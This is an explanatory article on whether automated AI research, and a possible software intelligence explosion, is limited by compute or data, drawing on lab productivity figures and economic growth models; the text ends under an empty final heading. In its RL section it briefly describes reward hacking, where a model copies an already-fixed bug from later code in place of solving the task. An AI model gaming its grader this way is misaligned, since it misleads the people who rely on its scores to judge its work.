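# Is automated AI research limited by data or by compute, and what does AI labs' spending on data show?

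## What AI research uses, and how much of it is automated

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of human AI researchers and engineers. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already use their own models for much of this work, including writing code, monitoring training runs and analysing results. If better models speed up research, and faster research yields still better models, AI progress could accelerate with little further help from people. The early computer scientist I. J. Good described this possibility in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

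Besides researchers, AI labs need computing power, or compute, to test ideas and train models, and data for the models to learn from. A bottleneck is an input so scarce and so hard to replace that adding more of the other inputs yields little. The two inputs most often proposed as bottlenecks on automated AI research are compute and training data, especially the practice tasks that labs use in the later stages of training.

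### How a model learns

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns language, facts and some ability to reason by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate worked examples of the behaviour the lab wants. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries a task many times without examples to copy. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

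This practice happens in an RL environment, a simulated setting in which the model can act. The task is the instruction the model receives, and the grader is the program or second model that scores the result. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed people at labs and at start-ups that sell environments. They give the example of a code repository. The environment supplies an operating system, the files and the tools to edit them. The task is to fix a bug that makes some of the project's tests fail. The grader runs the tests and checks that they pass. Other environments copy a holiday-rental website, a spreadsheet program or a financial data terminal, and one copy can support hundreds of tasks.

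A model can get a high score from a grader without doing what the task intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, in a carelessly built repository, the model may look up later versions of the code, where the bug is already fixed, and copy the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment.

RL tasks also need to be the right difficulty. Common RL methods compare several attempts at one task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks therefore become less useful as models improve, and a lab that wants to keep improving its models has to keep finding harder ones.

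### One improvement, from idea to release

Suppose a researcher wants to turn that last suggestion into a fixed rule, so that the training software drops every task as soon as the model solves it 70% of the time. Thinking of the rule, deciding that it deserves a test and planning the test all take researchers' labour. If the researcher discusses the plan with a model, that also takes inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model.

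Next, an engineer changes the training software and writes an evaluation to test whether the change helped. In 2026 a coding agent, a model that works through a job by itself using files and tools, would probably write most of this code, so the step uses a little labour and a lot of inference compute.

The team then trains several small models, some with the rule and some without, and perhaps tries 50% and 90% as well. These trials use experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Most ideas fail at this stage or help too little to be worth the trouble. If this one helps enough, the lab builds it into the main run that produces its next model. That run uses training compute and data (text for pretraining, examples for fine-tuning, and environments and tasks for RL). The new rule would raise the demand for data because it retires tasks sooner. During the run, staff or agents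 watch for crashes, bugs and signs of unsafe behaviour. The lab then tests the finished model and releases it, and serving it to customers uses inference compute again.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes much the same chain and warns that a failure at any point can hold up the whole chain. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure.

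*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress in two stages. Labour, inference compute and experiment compute go into finding better algorithms, which then combine with training compute and data to produce a more capable AI. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, links the two stages. One simple measure of its growth is the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which better algorithms cut by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

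Any of the five inputs could become a bottleneck, but the effects would not all be the same. A shortage of experiment compute would slow the discovery of new methods. If data were short, discoveries would continue, but each would improve the finished model less.

### What automation might lead to

People use "automation" loosely in this debate. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as any use of AI that accelerates AI research, and reserves "full automation" for the case where AI systems drive the entire process. The report divides the work between the two main jobs at a lab. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, look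 for bugs, build simulated environments and collect data. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI helped mostly with the engineering.

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would accelerate because AI improves AI software, without growth in hardware. Whether this will happen depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

Cunningham and colleagues consider AI able to do AI research if it can make technical improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A lab might have AI that meets this standard and still employ people, because habits change slowly or regulators require it.

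Progress can speed up long before AI research is fully automated, if AI takes over enough of the slow work. Even full automation might not speed it up if the researchers, human or AI, spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI can keep it going without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A lab that doubles its pace once with new tools and then stays at that pace has sped up, but its acceleration is not self-sustaining.

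I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, so he treated an answer to the first question as an answer to the last. Cunningham and colleagues reject this inference because useful ideas may become harder to find once the easy ones are gone, and an input that AI cannot supply may limit what the other inputs can achieve.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

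Coding was the first part of AI research to shift from people to AI models. Before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, its models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its codebase. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

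In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reports that until June 2026 the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its people worked.

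Usage kept rising through the autumn. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a follow-up with data to October, reports a median of $2,400 a day and a 90th percentile of $23,000. By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, as the Russian technology site ixbt reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

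OpenAI also estimated how often the agents finish a job without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% at launching them. They succeeded 25% of the time at writing the software that runs and serves models and, according to ixbt, only 29% at building environments for training and evaluation. That low score matters for the argument about data because RL environments are the kind of data that labs would most like their models to make. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed the mix of work they delegate as the models improved, so the trend does not measure performance on a fixed set of tasks.

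People still make most of the choices about what to research. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote in the months to August. When the company asked its specialists who came up with the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship models of late 2026, they mostly credited people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of the main ideas, ixbt reported, while some in pretraining said they had worked ideas out with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them thought human researchers were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but doubted that this would last.

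METR, which is outside the AI labs, measures progress with a standard set of tasks. It reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human professional if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

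OpenAI's in-house figures imply a much shorter horizon. Agents that finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a horizon of a few hours, around a tenth of METR's number. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks favour clear-cut problems which a program can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier, and that the gap between the two is growing. The comparison is rough, because researchers do not give agents a random sample of their work. METR's tasks are also the same for every model, which makes them better for following a trend. But the in-house figures are probably a better guide to how much of a lab's work an agent can take over today. By those figures, agents are able assistants that still need supervision.

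METR's staff came to a similar view of Anthropic after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Research there advances mainly through people working with AI, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even so, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI assistance accounted for most of the gain. It saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold the company back over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the review. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version, on the grounds that it was commercially sensitive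 and could help others go faster.

OpenAI's own documents contain some hints that compute is already tight. The company calls it a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025, but its stock of compute had also grown, so the increase cannot all be credited to agents. In the same month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, other models were using about 85% of the compute this freed, so spare compute is apparently put to use quickly. The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. These are only opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest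 that researchers would be slightly more willing to lose colleagues than compute.

A lab can add AI researchers by running more copies of a model, but this does not by itself give the lab more chips or real-world data. People who expect a software intelligence explosion think the added researchers will find ways to do more with the lab's existing chips and data, while skeptics think chips or data will run short first.

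## When AI improving AI becomes self-sustaining

Better AI can do more AI research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger. Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation and express this comparison as a condition that labs could check against their own data.

### From the Jones model to a feedback loop

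Jones's model has a stock of technology, which here is algorithmic efficiency, and a flow of new improvements that adds to it. A common version is:

new improvements = (research effort)^λ × (algorithmic efficiency)^(1 − β)

The exponents are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The number β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances.

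Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, and algorithmic efficiency has just doubled. To keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate, the flow of improvements has to double too. With the same research effort, it rises by only 68%, so percentage growth slows. Keeping the growth rate constant takes about a third more research effort. Each doubling of effort is therefore enough to maintain the growth rate through 2.4 doublings of efficiency. The 2.4 is λ divided by β, a ratio called the return to research.

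With a fixed number of researchers, progress would accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each idea made the next one easier to find. Economists have found that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

AI changes this because the technology can itself do research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a loop to the model, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort and finds still better algorithms. AI progress accelerates without additional people or chips if:

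return to research × research effort's elasticity to capabilities × capabilities' elasticity to algorithmic efficiency > 1

If the product is below 1, each trip around the loop produces a smaller percentage improvement than the last, so growth slows. At exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate. The elasticities can change over time, so an acceleration may start and later stop.

### The parameter r

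Other work on the software intelligence explosion uses a single number, r. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines it as the number of times software doubles each time the total thinking that has gone into research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

Forethought, a research organisation, considers the period after AI has fully automated AI research, when each doubling of software doubles the supply of AI researchers. Research also needs experiment compute, which Forethought holds fixed, so it gives labour a weight of one half. Doubling the labour then increases research effort by about 41%. The values of λ and β in the example above are Forethought's middle estimates. With those values, each doubling of software requires only 33% more effort to keep progress steady, so progress accelerates.

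r is αλ/β, where α is the weight of labour. Multiplying the return to research, 2.4, by 0.5 gives an r of 1.2. So r corresponds to the whole three-part product under full automation, and the return to research is only one part of that product.

Forethought's estimate of 1.2 starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought raises this figure to 4 because better algorithms also make models more capable, and because labs keep finding improvements to make after pretraining. It then lowers it to 1.2 because experiment compute and the scale of hardware would stop growing, and because returns probably worsen as software approaches its limits. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Forethought accordingly gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate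 at first.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published estimates of r, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. An r slightly above 1 would not produce a sudden explosion. Each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 11% less if r is 2.4.

### Putting numbers into the condition

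Forethought's r applies to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on more than fifty benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. By November 2026 the highest score was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to the website Globaia.

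When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because they use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and research staff and experiment compute have also grown about threefold a year. At that value, each doubling of efficiency requires doubling research effort.

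They set the elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency at 6.5, based on a comparison of models' index scores with their training compute. At that value, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much, which would be wrong if some algorithms help only in very large training runs.

Research effort would therefore have to double for every 4.5 points on the index, or grow by roughly 15% per point, compounded continuously (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

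Nobody has measured that effect directly. As a rough substitute, Cunningham and colleagues look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. Evidence from the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

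This calculation gives an average over the whole period, but the latest point probably adds more than the first did, because models recently became able to do whole jobs by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining, but do not rule out that it soon could be.

### How much more productive researchers are

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from a staff survey that Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. Its concerns included the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic framed them.

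AI also changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, but that they might never have built without AI. The time saved is then much larger than the value gained, so METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more value they created with AI. Cunningham and colleagues put the reported gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

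Even if staff really became four times as productive, research effort would not quadruple, because it also includes experiment compute. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, the fourfold gain would raise total effort by about 60%, or 3% per index point.

Other evidence suggests that the gains are real and that controlled trials can miss them. A METR trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced software developers. When METR (2026) tried to repeat it, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the results probably left out those who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It considered the new estimate unreliable but thought developers were probably getting more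 help from AI than a year earlier.

Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic. If a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption that each line is still as useful is a strong one, since agents can write long-winded code. A doubling of output over 16 points would be a gain of about 4% per point.

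By autumn 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the models have also improved by much more than 16 points. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5, which was already stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if the twelvefold gain were real, it would be no more than about 10% per point.

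Measured progress has sped up much less than these reported productivity gains would suggest. METR found that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index before October 2025, and about 29 a year afterwards. A large increase in research labour can produce a modest increase in pace. With Forethought's middle estimates, 12 times as much labour makes software progress only about 2.1 times as fast, because experiments still need compute and parallel work overlaps.

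Globaia's summary of the debate points out that METR's data fit a one-time jump to a new, constant pace as well as they fit a self-sustaining acceleration. Adding models from other labs also reduces the measured speedup from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single step up, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those models do make the acceleration clearer, but about a year of data is too little to show whether it is self-sustaining. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

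### How fast algorithms improve

The calibration also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ widely. The threefold figure covers only pretraining and is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023. Two estimates for the whole training process are 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. The table shows how each changes the threshold if research effort triples each year and the elasticity stays at 6.5.

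| Algorithmic progress per year | Part of training covered | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x | Whole process | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x | Whole process | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10 times a year, the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%, so AI progress would already be self-sustaining.

The measured growth of the index makes this reversal less likely. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also grew tenfold a year, models would have gained about 25 index points a year at an elasticity of 6.5. With threefold growth, they would have gained about 17, much closer to the 15 that METR measured at Anthropic before October 2025. Tenfold growth would match those 15 points only if the elasticity were about 4, which would put the threshold at about 12%, again above 9%. This check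 relies on one lab's version of the index and a long-run average for compute, so it doesn't rule out the reversal.

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, each unit of effort achieved less, which lowers the return to research and raises the threshold.

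### Where labour, compute and data enter

If human labour, experiment compute or inference compute is scarce and the other two cannot replace it, a more capable model adds less to research. This lowers the elasticity of research effort to capabilities and weakens the loop of AI improving AI. The strength of the loop therefore depends partly on how far labour can replace experiment compute.

A shortage of training compute or data would instead lower the elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. If a lack of good data halved that elasticity from 6.5 to 3.25, the threshold would double to about 31%. The size of this risk is uncertain because researchers disagree about how much of past algorithmic progress was really progress in data.

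A lab's budget can also be used to estimate how much research effort depends on capabilities. A well-run lab spends on each input until another dollar there would help no more than a dollar elsewhere, so the share of the budget spent on inference indicates how much research depends on AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by the value of a better model, measured in extra copies of the old one. Older data suggest that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. At those rates, inference would have to take up between half and all of the research budget for the result to reach the 15% threshold. Labs do not publish the share they spend on inference.

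Buying more inference may not help for long if agents mostly find the easy improvements. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of training. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half the compute. If AI reduces the compute for one step to a tenth, the whole run still needs 55% of the original compute. If AI reduces it to a hundredth, the whole run still needs just over 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI starts to improve the other step as well.

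The reasoning so far assumes that people, chips and data stay fixed. But better models bring in revenue and investment, which labs spend on more chips and data. Progress could therefore keep accelerating even if the software loop is too weak to sustain that by itself. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to work more slowly than the software loop.

### Work that only people can do

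In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, considers this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest.

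AI can then improve in two ways. It becomes more capable when it can do more of the tasks, and more efficient when it does more or better work on tasks it can already do with the same inference compute.

A software intelligence explosion requires fast enough progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The supply of AI labour does not grow, so it cannot keep up as ideas become harder to find.

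The tasks left to people limit how much research a lab can do, even with unlimited inference compute. Suppose more work on one task cannot make up for less on another. If AI takes over half the work, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at most doubles. If AI takes over 90%, output rises at most tenfold. Tadepalli assumes that more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. This raises the limits to about 6 and 370 times the original output. Labs would need enormous amounts of AI labour to get close to these limits.

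Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the range of task lengths in its tests to estimate how fast capability grows. Each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more compute. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough for an explosion.

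For algorithmic efficiency, the return is 1.07. Tadepalli calculates it by dividing the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Both returns are above 1, but the return for efficiency is only barely so.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different values for them. Capability and efficiency both had returns above 1 in 49% of the simulations, only capability did in 37%, and only efficiency did in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI labour is more likely than the tasks left to people to hold research back.

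Anthropic's own data give reason to be less confident about the return on capability. The company divided its model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each its models did. Globaia reports that the share of work led by AI rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though a person approved the results and none of the work was fully automated. At that pace, the share led by people would halve about once a year, whereas Tadepalli's method implies that the share AI cannot do halves every three to four months. The slower rate would make the return on capability about 1 instead of 3.45. Five months is a short period, and work that AI leads is not the same as work it could do alone, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on using time horizons.

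Tadepalli's method also ranks tasks only by how long they take. Epoch AI has listed 62 tasks done by staff at AI labs, and by its ratings, people still choose what to work on, decide what to release and allocate compute. Deciding which experiment gets the chips may take an hour, but AI may learn to do it well only long after it can complete a week of programming.

Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiment compute would prevent an explosion. It also assumes that people always do some of the AI research. If AI automated all of it, the human bottleneck would disappear, and Forethought's r would be a better guide to whether an explosion would happen.

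### Better AI research without better AI for everything else

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration applies only to the skills AI needs to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that make AI useful across the economy. AI could become much better at AI research while its legal advice or business judgement improved slowly.

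This could happen because algorithm research often gives quick, clear results. A program can measure whether a change makes training more efficient, so an agent can try thousands of changes and keep those that work. By contrast, a company's new strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and the reasons may still be unclear. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to other work that is easy to check, such as programming and much of mathematics. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled also applies to well-specified tasks, so it does not show that broad capabilities have sped up as much.

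Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithmic efficiency could keep accelerating while a lack of data makes each gain add less and less to broad capabilities. More training on existing kinds of data might be enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at practical work for which little suitable data exists.

The gap might also close again. Automated researchers that are good only at improving benchmark scores could still discover a method that lets models learn skills from much less data. If models could use it to keep learning on the job, a narrow acceleration could quickly become broad.

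## Whether experiments need more compute than labs will have

A lab that automates its research can add automated researchers much faster than it can add chips, which take months to make and install. People who doubt that this would cause a software intelligence explosion argue that progress would then depend almost entirely on the chips. Researchers can rarely predict which changes will improve a model, so they have to run tests, which take compute. Useful tests also have to grow with the largest models, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

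Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) disputes this argument but adds in its favour that each improvement takes more experiments than the last, because ideas get harder to find. A lab with a fixed number of chips would therefore slow down once it had made its experiments as efficient as possible.

### What labs spend on experiments

Labs already use far more compute to find out what works than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for users. Only about $500 million of the research and development money went to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and synthetic data.

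Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because it depends on a guess about one video model. Without that model, it would be about 12%.

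These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation. Chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs fail and while researchers look for bugs, whereas engineers work hard to keep them busy during a final run. AI researchers could recover some of this idle time without new chips.

Heavy spending on experiments doesn't prove that labs need so many of them. If compute is cheap compared with researchers' time, it makes sense to run an experiment that an hour's thought might have made unnecessary. The argument that compute will be a bottleneck depends on how much labs could substitute thought for experiments if thought became very cheap.

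### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often describe the trade-off between two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is:

research effort = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other can raise output. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1, the formula becomes compute^a × labour^(1 − a).

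Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, and the lab then multiplies its labour by 1,000 while keeping compute fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. If σ is 1, effort is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
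|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

The results are fairly close together with ten times the labour and diverge only when labour grows by much more, so modest speedups from today's agents are little evidence of what millions of AI researchers could do. The ceiling also rises in proportion to compute, so a lab that doubles its chips doubles the research effort it could reach with unlimited labour.

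In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour would affect progress once AI can fully replace human researchers. Below 1, research effort can never exceed the ceiling set by compute, so the lab ends up in the same position as one with a fixed number of researchers. Progress then accelerates only if each idea makes the next one easier to find, which they consider implausible. At exactly 1, acceleration is possible, but the weight of compute makes it harder. Above 1, compute matters less and less as labour grows, and whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research.

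Even an elasticity of 1 can rule out an explosion if compute has a large weight. In a well-run lab, that weight should equal compute's share of the research budget. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 59%. The share rises to about 75% if we count only research staff, include their equity, and use a broader measure of research compute. The midpoint is roughly two thirds, which leaves one third for labour.

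Estimates of the return to research that ignore this limit then fall by a factor of three. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all drop below 1. Forethought's earlier estimate of r already gave labour a weight of one half, so it falls by less, from 1.2 to 0.8. That is also too low for an acceleration. However, the budget share reflects only one point in time. As AI labour becomes abundant, compute's weight will shrink if compute and labour are good substitutes and grow if they are complements.

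### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that a lab shifts towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and that the size of the shift measures the elasticity. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips and the lab responds by using 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. If it uses 5% more, the elasticity is about 0.5.

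Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. One uses the amount of research compute as the input and estimates an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and compute per researcher rose by even more, so the two look like strong substitutes.

The other version assumes that experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, so it calculates how many a lab can run by dividing research compute by training compute. If a lab doubles both, it can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

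The compute data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Labs do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent about three to nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. The method uses only changes over time, so assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio was constant, but both estimates could be wrong if it varied. The problem is worse for the near-frontier version, because a constant ratio means that the number of experiments never changed. That version also has the same compute figures on both sides of its equation, so the fact that it explains 98% of the variation is not strong evidence for it.

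The wage data have gaps too. Whitfill and Wu had financial statements showing total pay only for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the other years and labs, they estimated wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Their headcounts include staff who do no research. The sample has only 27 observations, each for one lab in one year.

Restricting the sample to DeepMind, which has the best wage data, hardly changes the results. Calculating compute prices differently matters more, lowering the higher estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. At 0.89, compute and labor are barely complements, and with equal weights research effort could still rise more than 300-fold. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

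The speedup in AI progress since 2025 cannot settle the matter either, because the elasticity it implies depends on how much research labour has grown. If Anthropic has twelve times as much research labour, Forethought's middle estimates, which assume an elasticity of 1, imply a 2.1-fold speedup. An elasticity of 0.5 would make it about 1.4-fold, and an elasticity of 2 would make it 2.6-fold. METR measured a speedup of 1.4 to 1.9, which seems to favour the lower elasticities. But if labour has only quadrupled, the predicted speedup is 1.3 at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.5 at 1 and 1.6 at 2, and METR's measurement would fit an elasticity of 1 or more.

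Experiments inside labs would give better evidence. A lab could randomly assign different amounts of compute to its researchers and compare how much each group improves its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the amount of labour, and using AI agents instead of people to keep the cost down. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the managers expected little from doubling researchers alone but a lot from doubling both, compute would probably be a serious bottleneck. Outsiders could do some of this work with small models, but only a few companies can afford to check the results in a frontier training run.

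### How large a useful experiment has to be

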